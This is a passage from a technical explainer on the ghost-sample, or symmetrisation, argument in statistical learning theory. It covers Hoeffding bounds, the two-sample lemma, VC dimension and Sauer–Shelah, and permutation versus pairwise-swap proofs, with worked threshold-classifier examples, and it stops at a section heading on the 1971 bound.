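# Ghost samples and symmetrisation: how to turn training error into a guarantee about unseen data

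## The problem: judging a hypothesis on the data that selected it

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to past data will also work on new data. Its characteristic result is the generalisation bound, an inequality that holds with high probability and limits how much worse a learned rule can do on new data than on the data used to learn it. The ghost-sample argument, or symmetrisation, is a standard way to prove such a bound. The proof compares the training data with a hypothetical second sample of the same size from the same source, and uses the fact that the two samples are interchangeable.

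Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the theory behind it in Moscow in the 1960s. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) dates the decisive results to July and September 1966. Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced them in a three-page note, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events* (1968), and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971).

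### Loss, risk and the training sample

An observation is a pair (x, y) of an input and a label, and a hypothesis h is a function that predicts the label from the input. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. The usual choice for classification is the zero–one loss, which is 1 if h(x) differs from y and 0 if they agree. The population risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new observation, which for zero–one loss is the probability of a mistake. The learner cannot compute R(h) because it does not know the distribution that generates the observations. It does have a training sample S of n independent observations from that distribution, and from S it can compute the empirical risk R_S(h), or training error, which is the average loss of h on S.

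The learner picks from a hypothesis class H, a set of candidates fixed before the data arrive. Threshold classifiers on the real line are about the simplest infinite class. Each input is one number, such as a blood test result, and the hypothesis h_a predicts label 1 when x ≤ a and label 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner gets n = 10,000 labelled results and chooses the cut-off a that makes the fewest mistakes on them, with a training error of 0.08. The question is how much larger the population risk of h_a could be.

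Here, "generalisation" refers only to that gap. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) defines a classifier as generalising well when its empirical risk is close to its population risk, even if both are high. A rule that errs on 40% of the training data and 41% of new data generalises very well, but it is a poor rule.

### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

Suppose first that no choosing takes place: a doctor writes down the cut-off a = 5.2 before seeing any data. The 10,000 losses of this hypothesis are then independent random numbers with mean R(h), and the empirical risk is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, controls such averages. For any loss with values between 0 and 1, and any ε > 0,

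P( |R_S(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the failure probability, and solving for ε gives ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ), which is 0.0136 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. This means that the probability of drawing a sample whose empirical risk differs from the true risk by 0.0136 or more is at most 5%. The inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that h does not depend on the sample, a condition that Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi emphasise in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*.

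### What goes wrong when the data do the choosing

A learner that memorises its training sample breaks the condition as badly as possible. Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let every label be a fair coin flip independent of x, so that every hypothesis has population risk 1/2. The learner's hypothesis h_S looks up the input in the training sample, returns the stored label if it finds one, and returns 1 otherwise. Its training error is always 0. A new input matches a stored one with probability zero, so on new data h_S predicts 1 and is wrong half the time.

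A hypothesis fixed in advance has a probability of 2 to the power −10,000 of predicting 10,000 coin flips without a mistake. The memorising rule makes no mistakes on any sample it is trained on. Its true error can be high even when the labels contain no noise. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, the label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from there up, so a single threshold predicts it perfectly, but the memorising rule still has true error 1/2.

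This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, because the losses of h_S on S are no longer independent draws with mean R(h_S) once S has been used to choose h_S. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the difficulty to using one sample both to fit the model and to estimate its error. Bousquet and colleagues describe it in terms of bad samples. Each fixed hypothesis has a set of samples on which its empirical risk is a poor estimate of its true risk. Each such set has probability at most δ, but the sets differ between hypotheses. A learner that searches for low training error tends to choose a hypothesis for which the observed sample is bad.

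Ordinary selection also makes training error misleadingly low, though less severely than memorising does. Suppose 1,000 rules guess at random, independently of one another, and we score them on ten observations. Any given rule gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the probability that at least one rule does so is about 62%.

Gammerman and Vovk recount an argument about this in the summer of 1965 between Chervonenkis and Yakov Khurgin, a Moscow professor. Khurgin held that a probabilistic statement true for all decision rules must be true for the one the algorithm chose. Chervonenkis answered that the chance of meeting a syphilitic at random in Moscow might be one in 100,000, but that it is much higher in a venereal clinic, which is also in Moscow, and that looking for the best rule is like visiting the clinic. Khurgin had treated "for each h, the probability of failure is at most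 δ" as if it implied "the probability that some h fails is at most δ". The learner needs the second statement, which is stronger than what Hoeffding's inequality provides.

### A held-out sample, real or imaginary

Anyone with enough data can easily avoid this problem by keeping 10,000 further observations out of training and measuring the error of h_S on them. With probability at least 0.95, this test error lies within 0.0136 of R(h_S), the same bound as for the doctor's cut-off.

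Hoeffding's inequality applies to the test error, even though h_S depends on data, because we can condition on S. This means holding the training sample fixed and considering only the remaining randomness, which here is that of the test sample. The hypothesis h_S is then a fixed function. The test observations are independent of S, so conditioning does not change their distribution, and every requirement of the inequality is met. The failure probability is therefore at most 0.05 for each possible training sample, and so also when averaged over training samples. The argument works for any learner, including the memorising one, whose test error will be near 1/2, so the test will show how poorly it predicts.

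The protection lasts only as long as the test sample is not used to choose the hypothesis. An engineer who tries 100 models on the same test sample and keeps the best has started to use it as training data.

A ghost sample S′ is a held-out sample that exists only inside a proof. It has the same size n and the same distribution as the training sample S, and it is independent of S. Bousquet and colleagues stress that it is a mathematical technique and requires no extra data. Because S′ is imaginary, we can't measure a test error on it and have to use it indirectly. By the conditioning argument, the error of h_S on S′ would nearly always be close to R(h_S). So if the training error were far below R(h_S), it would usually be far below the error on S′ too (the two-sample lemma makes this exact). The proof can therefore compare errors on two finite samples from the same distribution instead of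 comparing the training error with an unknown expectation.

That alone gives no useful guarantee for the memorising rule, whose training error is still 0 and whose ghost error is still about 1/2. A useful guarantee also requires some limit on the hypothesis class.

### All hypotheses at once

The usual strategy is to bound the uniform deviation, the largest value of |R(h) − R_S(h)| over all h in the class. If that is at most ε, then the gap for the chosen hypothesis h_S is at most ε, however the learner chose it. According to Gammerman and Vovk, the phrase "uniform convergence" entered the subject when Khurgin complained that Vapnik and Chervonenkis were demanding it, and Chervonenkis agreed that they were. If the learner minimises training error, the same bound also limits how much worse h_S can be than h*, the hypothesis in the class with the smallest population risk. Since h_S does at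 least as well as h* on the sample, and each of their empirical risks is within ε of the corresponding population risk, R(h_S) ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

For a finite class the union bound does the job. It is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. With N hypotheses, each failing with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), the chance that any of them fails is at most 2N exp(−2nε²), and solving for ε gives

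ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the number of hypotheses increases. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.0136 for one hypothesis, 0.0204 for a hundred (which the engineer with the test sample can still claim), and 0.0296 for a million. Gammerman and Vovk consider it a real breakthrough that Vapnik and Chervonenkis included N in a bound at all, which many of their colleagues thought unnecessary.

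The union bound doesn't work for threshold classifiers. There is one for every real number, and adding the same positive number infinitely many times gives infinity, so the bound is useless. Bousquet and colleagues show that the bound can be adapted to a countable class by giving each hypothesis its own share of δ, fixed before seeing the data, but the set of threshold classifiers is uncountable.

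A computer that stores a threshold in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ of them, so the finite formula applies and gives a reasonable bound of 0.049. With 32 bits it gives 0.036. But the guarantee should not worsen when the format uses more bits and the predictions hardly change. It does because the union bound adds up failure probabilities as if no two hypotheses ever failed together, even though the cut-offs 5.2 and 5.2000001 fail on practically the same samples.

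### Counting labellings instead of hypotheses

On a finite list of inputs, most of those thresholds are indistinguishable. If n distinct points lie on the line, moving the cut-off a changes a prediction only when a passes over a point. The cut-off therefore has n + 1 possible places (below all the points, in one of the n − 1 gaps, or at or above the last point), which give n + 1 distinct labellings out of 2ⁿ conceivable ones.

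The growth function of a class is the largest number of distinct labellings that its hypotheses can produce on any set of n points. It is n + 1 for thresholds and 2ⁿ for the class of all functions, which includes the memorising rules. With the true labels fixed, each labelling corresponds to exactly one pattern of right and wrong predictions, so counting labellings also counts the possible error patterns.

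The ghost sample makes this count usable. Two thresholds in the same gap have the same empirical risk on S, but they can have different population risks, because R(h) depends on what h does everywhere. Once R(h) is replaced by the error on S′, the proof can treat hypotheses as identical if they agree on all 2n points of the pooled sample, training and ghost together. For n = 10,000, this reduces uncountably many thresholds to at most 20,001 distinct cases.

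Computing a growth function exactly is often hard, so it is usually replaced by a single number, the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labelling of that set. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they shatter any single point but no pair, since no cut-off labels the right-hand point 1 and the left-hand point 0. Half-spaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. Bousquet and colleagues give the example of the family sign(sin(tx)), which has a single parameter t and infinite VC dimension.

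The Sauer–Shelah bound, to which the names of Vapnik and Chervonenkis also belong, turns this number into a bound on the growth function. If the VC dimension is d, then on n points the class produces at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

labellings, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n ≥ d ≥ 1 this sum is at most (en/d)ᵈ. With d = 1 it equals n + 1, so for thresholds it is exact.

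The proof is by induction on n, removing one point at each step. Each labelling of the remaining n − 1 points extends to the last point in either one way or two. If b of them extend in two ways, the total number of labellings is the number on n − 1 points plus b. Those b labellings cannot shatter any set of d points, since adding the last point would then give a shattered set of size d + 1. So b obeys the bound for n − 1 and d − 1, while the number of labellings on n − 1 points obeys the bound for n − 1 and d. By Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients, these two bounds add up to the bound for n and d.

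A growth function either equals 2ⁿ for every n or eventually grows no faster than a polynomial. For example, on a pooled sample of 20,000 points, a class of VC dimension 10 produces at most about 2 × 10³⁷ of the roughly 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible labellings. The bound depends on the natural logarithm of the smaller number, which is only about 86.

*In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) notes that the 1968 announcement stated the combinatorial result without proof, most likely for lack of space. The version that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 has an exponent that is too large by one, so it gives n² + 1 for thresholds when the correct value is n + 1. Norbert Sauer published the best possible form in 1972. The error makes little difference, again because only the logarithm matters.

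### The order of the steps

A typical ghost-sample proof, on the pattern of the 1971 paper, runs in this order:

1. Bring in S′ and replace the population risk of each hypothesis by its error on S′, at the cost of a constant factor in the probability and a smaller gap to work with.
2. Condition on the pooled sample of 2n observations, leaving random only which of them count as training and which as ghost.
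3. Keep one hypothesis for each labelling of the pooled points. The growth function at 2n limits how many remain, and with the points held still the list no longer depends on chance.
4. For a single hypothesis on the list, bound the probability that a random division of the points makes its two error rates differ by the gap from step 1. Many later proofs, Zhao's outline among them, use random signs here, and averages over such signs lead to Rademacher complexity, another measure of the size of a class.
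5. Apply the union bound over the list.
6. Average over all pooled samples, set the resulting bound equal to δ, and solve for ε.

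## Bringing in the second sample

The first step replaces the population risk R(h) by R_S′(h), the error of h on the ghost sample S′. The two-sample lemma, Lemma 2 in the 1971 paper of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, justifies this. (Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call it the symmetrisation lemma.) For zero–one loss, if nε² ≥ 2, then

P( sup |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 P( sup |R_S(h) − R_S′(h)| > ε/2 ).

Both suprema are over all h in H. The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, which is the largest of them if there is a largest. The left-hand side is the probability that the uniform deviation exceeds ε, and the right-hand side involves only errors on the 2n pooled observations. With n = 10,000, the condition holds for every ε of at least 0.0142.

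### The proof

We call a training sample S bad if some hypothesis h has |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε. The left-hand side of the lemma is the probability that S is bad.

We hold S fixed by conditioning on it, suppose that it is bad, and choose one hypothesis h₀ whose gap exceeds ε. S is the only random quantity this choice depends on. The choice also depends on the true risks R(h), but these are fixed numbers, and a proof may use them even though the learner doesn't know them.

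**Apply Chebyshev's inequality to the ghost sample.** This inequality states that a random variable lies more than t from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by t². With S held fixed, h₀ is a fixed function, and its losses on S′ are n independent variables equal to 0 or 1 with mean R(h₀). Each has variance R(h₀)(1 − R(h₀)), which is at most 1/4, so their average has variance at most 1/(4n). Taking t = ε/2,

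P( |R_S′(h₀) − R(h₀)| > ε/2, given S ) ≤ (1/4n) / (ε²/4) = 1/(nε²) ≤ 1/2.

So with probability at least one half, the ghost error of h₀ is within ε/2 of its true risk.

When that happens, the training error is more than ε from R(h₀) and the ghost error is at most ε/2 from it. By the triangle inequality, the two errors differ by more than ε/2. Since h₀ belongs to H, the supremum on the right-hand side of the lemma is also more than ε/2.

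**Average over S.** Because S and S′ are independent, Fubini's theorem lets us compute a joint probability by first finding the probability over S′ for each fixed S and then averaging over S. For a bad S the inner probability is at least 1/2, and for any other S it is at least 0. Hence

P( sup |R_S(h) − R_S′(h)| > ε/2 ) ≥ ½ P( S is bad ),

and multiplying by 2 gives the lemma.

Suppose the cut-off with training error 0.08 on 10,000 blood tests has a true risk of 0.20, and ε = 0.1. Its ghost error has mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.004. By Chebyshev's inequality, the ghost error is within 0.05 of 0.20 with probability at least 0.99. In that case, it exceeds the training error by at least 0.07.

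The proof uses only one hypothesis for each S, so the lemma holds however large H is. It holds even for the class that contains every memorising rule, although both probabilities are then close to 1. The size of H matters only when we bound the right-hand side, where the hypothesis chosen in the supremum can depend on both samples.

### Why the ghost sample must have no part in the choice

Chebyshev's inequality applies to the losses of h₀ on S′ because the choice of h₀ does not depend on S′. The whole proof relies on this reasoning, which is the same reasoning that justifies a held-out test set.

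The proof fails if the choice of h₀ can also depend on S′. Suppose the labels are coin flips and H contains every rule that stores a finite list of labelled inputs. Someone who sees both samples can choose the rule that stores all 20,000 labels. Its training error is 0 and its true risk is 1/2, so it qualifies as h₀ for any ε below 1/2. But its ghost error is also 0. With ε = 0.1, Chebyshev's inequality gives a rule chosen without seeing S′ at most a 1% chance of a ghost error more than 0.05 from its true risk, but here that happens every time. The training and ghost errors are equal, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the true risk is higher.

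The lemma still holds for this class, but the proof has to use the rule that stores only the labels in S. That rule's error on the ghost sample is near 1/2. Anyone checking a ghost-sample proof should therefore find where the bad hypothesis is introduced and check that this hypothesis depends only on S.

The class may depend on S. Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, needed a bound only for hypotheses that satisfy a stability condition on the training sample. They prove a one-sided version of the lemma, which they credit essentially to Mendelson and Philips (2004), for a subclass that may depend on S and on a further unlabelled sample. The same proof works because conditioning on those two samples fixes the subclass while leaving S′ random. Later in the argument, exchanging observations between S and S′ can change which hypotheses are in the subclass,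 so Mehta and Gray need an additional lemma to show that most ghost observations satisfy a weaker form of the condition.

### A ghost sample from the wrong distribution

Now suppose S′ is independent of S but comes from another distribution, under which h has risk Q(h). Chebyshev's inequality still applies, but it places the ghost error near Q(h₀) instead of R(h₀). If Q(h) and R(h) differ by at most Δ for every hypothesis, the triangle inequality shows that h₀'s errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2 − Δ. The argument therefore still works when the shift is small, but the bound is no longer useful once Δ reaches ε/2.

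A larger shift can hide the problem completely. Let H contain the cut-offs between 4 and 6, and suppose every ghost patient has a test result of 2 and the label 1. Every cut-off in H classifies all these patients correctly, so every ghost error is 0. The ghost error then never exceeds the training error, however far the training error falls below the true risk. Mendelson's *A Few Notes on Statistical Learning Theory* gives the extreme case of two distributions supported on disjoint sets, where data from one are meaningless for measuring distances under the other.

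For this step, it is enough that S′ is independent of S and that each hypothesis has the same expected loss under both. The two samples do not need the same distribution here, but the swapping step requires it, so proofs assume it from the start.

### When no hypothesis is the worst

A hypothesis with the largest gap may not exist, even for thresholds, though many presentations, including the online notes *Symmetrization (where we start seeing ghost samples)*, take h₀ to be one. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let every label be 0, and let the training sample be the single observation x = 0.7. The hypothesis h_a predicts 1 when x ≤ a and 0 otherwise, so its true risk is a. Its training error is 0 for a below 0.7 and 1 from there up. The gap therefore approaches 0.7 as a rises towards 0.7, but it drops to 0.3 at a = 0.7 and keeps falling after that, so no threshold attains the supremum of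 0.7.

Nowak (2009), in *The Proof of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) Inequality*, avoids the difficulty by taking any hypothesis whose gap exceeds ε, if there is one, and an arbitrary hypothesis otherwise. This is enough for the proof because the supremum exceeds ε exactly when some hypothesis's gap does. In the example with ε = 0.6, any cut-off strictly between 0.6 and 0.7 works.

The strict inequality matters because if the event were "the supremum is at least ε", it would occur in the example with ε = 0.7, although no hypothesis has a gap of 0.7. The lemma remains true with "at least" on both sides, but the proof then needs one more line, which applies the argument to a slightly smaller ε and lets it increase to the original value.

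Vapnik and Chervonenkis, like Mendelson, fix S before choosing h₀, so they only need a suitable hypothesis to exist for each bad S. Nowak writes h₀ as a function of S inside a probability, which also requires the choice to be measurable. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) examines technical conditions of this kind.

### Where the 2 comes from

Without the condition nε² ≥ 2, the same proof gives the factor 1/(1 − 1/(nε²)) in place of 2, provided that nε² is greater than 1. Some values:

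| n | ε | nε² | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | none |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.01414 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 25 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 100 | 1.01 |

The factor of 2 is thus the value at the edge of the permitted range, and for gaps that matter in practice the true factor is only a few per cent above 1. The choice of edge is a convenience, and requiring nε² ≥ 4 instead would give a factor of 4/3.

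The condition costs nothing in the end. The theorem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis derive from the lemma bounds the probability of a uniform deviation above ε by

4 m(2n) exp(−nε²/8),

where m is the growth function. If nε² is below 2, this expression is more than 3, which is no bound on a probability at all.

A sharper inequality does not help much either. Replacing Chebyshev's inequality with Hoeffding's gives a bound of 2 exp(−nε²/2) on the failure probability of the ghost sample, which is at most 1/2 only when nε² is at least 2.77. That matches the condition in the lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization*, apart from the boundary case. Hoeffding's inequality is far stronger for larger nε², but the factor is already near 1 there, and it enters the final bound only through a logarithm. For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the 1971 theorem gives ε = 0.107. Removing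 the 2 would lower this to 0.104.

The comparison can also be reversed. If both samples have uniform deviation at most ε, then no hypothesis has errors on them that differ by more than 2ε. From this Vapnik and Chervonenkis deduce

P( sup |R_S(h) − R_S′(h)| > 2ε ) ≤ 2 P( sup |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε ).

Up to constants, the two-sample difference is therefore small with high probability if and only if the uniform deviation is. They use this second inequality to prove that their condition for uniform convergence is necessary as well as sufficient.

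### Bounding one direction only

A learner usually worries about a training error that is too low, not one that is too high. The one-sided lemma covers this case:

P( sup (R(h) − R_S(h)) > ε ) ≤ 2 P( sup (R_S′(h) − R_S(h)) > ε/2 ).

The terms on the right are in this order because the ghost error should be above the training error when the training error is below the true risk.

The proof now needs only that the ghost error of h₀ does not fall more than ε/2 below its mean. The notes *Symmetrization* still use Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds deviations in both directions, and so they keep the condition nε² ≥ 2. Mehta and Gray use the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which states that a variable with variance σ² falls t or more below its mean with probability at most σ²/(σ² + t²). With σ² = 1/(4n) and t = ε/2, this bound is 1/(1 + nε²), so the condition weakens to nε² ≥ 1. For losses between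 0 and b, it becomes n ≥ (b/ε)². The exact factor is 1 + 1/(nε²), which is finite for every n and ε. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, it equals 2, while Chebyshev's inequality gives no finite factor.

It is even possible to keep the whole gap. *A second look at the theory of generalization* explains the factor 2 by supposing that the ghost error is distributed symmetrically about R(h₀). Half the time it would then fall on the opposite side of R(h₀) from the training error, and the two errors would differ by more than ε, not just ε/2. The number of ghost errors has a binomial distribution, which is not quite symmetric. Greenberg and Mohri (2013), however, proved that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability above 1/n reaches its mean with probability greater than 1/4, a result that *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) uses for ratio bounds with a factor of 4. In the one-sided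 lemma, R(h₀) is greater than ε, so the result applies whenever ε ≥ 1/n, and

P( sup (R(h) − R_S(h)) > ε ) ≤ 4 P( sup (R_S′(h) − R_S(h)) > ε ).

This is a good trade because it quadruples the exponent and only doubles the factor in front. For a single hypothesis, the swapping step bounds the probability of a one-sided difference above g by exp(−ng²/2), and g is now ε instead of ε/2. For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the final one-sided bound falls from 0.104 to 0.053.

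### Losses other than zero–one

Chebyshev's inequality depends on the losses only through their variance. Let v be the largest variance that the loss of any hypothesis in H has on a new observation. The ghost error then differs from its mean by more than ε/2 with probability at most 4v/(nε²). To get a factor of 2, this bound must be at most 1/2, which requires nε² ≥ 8v. Mendelson, following Giné and Zinn, gives this general form in a theorem that also introduces random signs. For losses between 0 and 1, v is at most 1/4, so the condition is again nε² ≥ 2. For values between −1 and 1, v can be as large as 1, so the condition becomes nε² ≥ 8.

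A small variance relaxes the condition. If no hypothesis in H errs on more than 1% of new observations, v is at most 0.0099, and with n = 10,000 the lemma holds for ε ≥ 0.0029 instead of ε ≥ 0.0142. But v is the maximum variance over H, so a single hypothesis with a high variance removes this advantage.

Mendelson's proof also shows that the step depends only on β, the smallest probability, over all h in H, that the ghost error of h is within ε/2 of R(h). The lemma holds with the factor 1/β. Chebyshev's inequality is a convenient way to show that β is at least 1/2, but any other proof of this would do.

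### A larger ghost sample

Since nobody collects the ghost sample, it can be as large as we like. The standard choice is n points, which weakens the bound. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality has the exponent −2nε², while the 1971 theorem has −nε²/8, which is sixteen times smaller in magnitude. A factor of four comes from replacing ε by ε/2. The other factor of four comes from comparing the training error with the error on S′, which is just as noisy, instead of with an accurate estimate.

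Let S′ have m observations, and allow the ghost error to be a distance t from the true risk instead of ε/2. The same proof gives

P( sup |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ P( sup |R_S(h) − R_S′(h)| > ε − t ) / (1 − 1/(4mt²)),

provided that 4mt² is greater than 1. Choosing t = 1/√(2m) keeps the factor at 2. Even for m = n = 10,000 this t is only 0.0071, much less than half of any ε that the final bound could deliver. The original lemma gives up ε/2 mainly because it makes the formula tidy.

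Devroye (1982), in *Bounds for the uniform deviation of empirical measures*, recovered the exponent completely, with a bound of the form

c m(n²) exp(−2nε²),

where c is an explicit constant. The proof uses a ghost sample of n² − n observations, so that the pooled sample has n². With t = 1/n, the gap shrinks only from ε to ε − 1/n, and the factor in front of the probability is about 4/3. The price is that the growth function is now evaluated at n² instead of 2n. For a class whose growth function is polynomial this roughly doubles its logarithm, which is usually worth paying for an exponent sixteen times as large.

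An intermediate size can do better still. When we divide the pooled observations at random, the training error differs from the pooled average by m/(n + m) times its difference from the ghost error. Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement then bounds the probability of a difference above g, for one hypothesis, by 2 exp(−2n (m/(n+m))² g²). Combining this with the count of labellings for thresholds gives the following values of ε, for n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and t = 1/√(2m):

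| Ghost size m | t | Labellings of the pooled sample | Final ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 20,001 | 0.0605 |
| 100,000 | 0.0022 | 110,001 | 0.0333 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 1,010,001 | 0.0312 |
| 99,990,000 | 0.0001 | 100,000,001 | 0.0338 |

The first row changes only t, and this greatly improves on the 0.107 of the 1971 theorem. Using a ghost sample ten times the size of S nearly halves the bound again. Beyond about a hundred times the size of S, a larger ghost sample removes very little more noise, and the growing number of labellings makes the bound slightly worse.

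*Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* has a similar example for a more refined bound that accounts for the variance. With 1,000 training observations, VC dimension 10, failure probability 0.01 and a training error of 0.2, the bound on the ghost error is 0.4203 for ghost samples 15 to 18 times the size of S. A related work, *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning*, finds that being free to choose the ghost sample's size helps significantly in some noisy situations.

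Most proofs nevertheless use two samples of the same size. This pairs the i-th training observation with the i-th ghost observation, so the proof can swap the two without moving any others.

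## Swapping observations and counting behaviours

After the two-sample lemma, the proof still has to bound the probability that

sup |R_S(h) − R_S′(h)| > ε/2.

This event involves only the 2n pooled observations, so we can bound its probability by counting.

### Holding the pooled sample still

The training and ghost observations are 2n independent draws from one distribution, so every ordering of them is equally likely. We can therefore draw them in two stages without changing the joint distribution of the two samples. We first draw 2n observations, then randomly assign n to the training half and n to the ghost half, without regard to their values. Vapnik and Chervonenkis express this as an average over all (2n)! orderings of the pooled sample.

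Once we condition on the pooled sample, only its split into the training and ghost samples is random. The probability of the event is then the proportion of splits in which some hypothesis has error rates on the two samples that are more than ε/2 apart.

With n = 2 we can do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose the four pooled blood test results are 3, 4, 6 and 7, with labels 1, 1, 0 and 1. Threshold classifiers, which predict 1 when x ≤ a, then have only five possible behaviours, meaning patterns of right and wrong predictions:

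| Cut-off a | Results it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| below 3 | 3, 4, 7 |
| from 3 up to 4 | 4, 7 |
| from 4 up to 6 | 7 |
| from 6 up to 7 | 6, 7 |
| 7 or above | 6 |

There are six ways to choose which two results form the ghost sample. A cut-off can get both ghost results wrong and both training results right only if it makes exactly two errors and those two results form the ghost sample. Two behaviours make exactly two errors, one on 4 and 7 and the other on 6 and 7. The ghost sample is each of these pairs with probability 1/6, so the probability that some cut-off fails in this way is 2/6. A cruder union bound allows 1/6 for each of the five behaviours, which gives 5/6. The general proof uses the cruder bound, but with a far smaller probability for each behaviour.

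### Why the union bound is valid here

The union bound adds probabilities over a list, which must be fixed before we randomly assign the pooled points to the two halves. The labellings that a class can produce on these points don't depend on which half each point is in, so we can choose one representative hypothesis for each labelling before the assignment. For each representative, the only random quantity is then how its errors divide between the halves.

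The learner's choice h_S depends on how the points are dealt into the two halves, since moving a point from one half to the other can change which cut-off has the fewest training errors. A probability bound for one fixed hypothesis therefore doesn't apply directly to h_S, even with the pooled sample fixed. But some representative on the list always agrees with h_S on all 2n points, so a bound that holds for every representative at once also holds for h_S.

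Conditioning on S alone does not work, even though thresholds produce only 10,001 labellings of the training sample. Once S is fixed, R_S(h) and R(h) are both constants, so the gap between them is not random. Keeping S′ random doesn't help, because R_S(h) − R_S′(h) then varies around the unknown gap R_S(h) − R(h) instead of around zero. The list of 10,001 labellings would also be too short, because cut-offs that agree on S can still have different true risks, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out.

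Some published proofs skip the step of conditioning on the pooled sample. The short proof in Bousquet and colleagues multiplies the growth function by the unconditional probability for a single function, even though the list of labellings depends on the data. Their next proof, which uses random signs, supplies the missing conditioning by taking an outer expectation over the pooled sample.

### Permutations or pairwise swaps

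Take one representative that makes k errors on the 2n pooled points, and deal the points at random. The number j of its errors that land in the training half has a hypergeometric distribution, the distribution of the number of marked balls in a handful drawn without replacement:

P(j) = C(k, j) C(2n − k, n − j) / C(2n, n).

The two error rates are j/n and (k − j)/n. They differ by more than ε/2 exactly when j/n is more than ε/4 from its mean, k/(2n). Vapnik and Chervonenkis state that this has probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/8), but omit the proof as "simple but long". A short proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for sampling without replacement. For a deviation of ε/4, it gives the bound 2 exp(−2n(ε/4)²) = 2 exp(−nε²/8).

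The other method keeps the observations in pairs and tosses a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the i-th training observation with the i-th ghost observation. Let Δᵢ(h) be the loss of h on the i-th ghost observation minus its loss on the i-th training observation, so that it equals −1, 0 or 1. A swap reverses its sign. After the coin tosses, the difference between the error rates is

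(1/n) Σ σᵢ Δᵢ(h),

where the σᵢ are Rademacher signs, independent and equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each. With the pairs fixed, the terms of the sum are independent, have mean zero and lie between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality for variables with a range of length 2 gives 2 exp(−2n(ε/2)²/4), which is again 2 exp(−nε²/8). MLweb's *My first VC bound* works through this version in full for one-sided deviations.

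Permutations and pairwise swaps reach the same bound, but the underlying probabilities differ. Let n = 4, and suppose a hypothesis is wrong on four of the eight pooled points. If the points are dealt at random into two halves of four, all four errors land in the ghost half with probability 1/70. With swaps, the probability is 1/16 if each pair contains one error, and 0 if some pair contains two. A random pairing puts the errors in four different pairs with probability 16/70, so averaging over pairings gives 16/70 × 1/16 = 1/70, the same as for permutations. Pairwise swaps condition on the pairing and permutations do not, so for some pairings the probability is higher than average.

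The choice between permutations and pairwise swaps affects the exponent. Suppose n = 10,000 and a hypothesis is wrong on half of the pooled points. The difference between its error rates has standard deviation 0.0071 under random permutations, and 0.0100 under swaps if every pair contains exactly one error. For that worst pairing, the exponent −nε²/8 is essentially right. For permutations it is too small by a factor of two, because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the training half using up half of the pool. Serfling's inequality of 1974 does, and it improves the exponent to almost exactly −nε²/4. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give this larger exponent in their proof sketch, but it cannot be obtained with pairwise swaps.

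Swaps need weaker assumptions than general permutations. The i-th training and ghost observations must have the same distribution, and the pairs must be independent, but different pairs may have different distributions. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) studies a learner that receives examples from several tasks, each with its own distribution. Its proof swaps examples only within a task, since a general permutation would mix the tasks and change the joint distribution. The paper calls this step the "second symmetrization", but most texts use that name for a different step, described below. Permutations also work with samples of unequal size, so proofs with a large ghost sample, such as Devroye's, use them.

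A proof that puts random signs inside a supremum must justify them for all hypotheses jointly. MLweb and Nowak both justify the signs by arguing that Δᵢ(h) has a symmetric distribution for each h, which is enough for one hypothesis but not for a supremum over many. Suppose a pair of variables takes the values (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) with probability 1/3 each. Each variable on its own is symmetric. The larger of the two equals 1 with probability 1/3, but if we multiply both by the same random sign, this probability rises to 1/2. The differences Δᵢ(h) cannot behave like this, because exchanging two observations reverses the sign of Δᵢ(h) for every h at once while leaving the joint distribution of the samples unchanged. Bousquet and colleagues correctly use this exchange to justify the signs.

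### The 1971 bound

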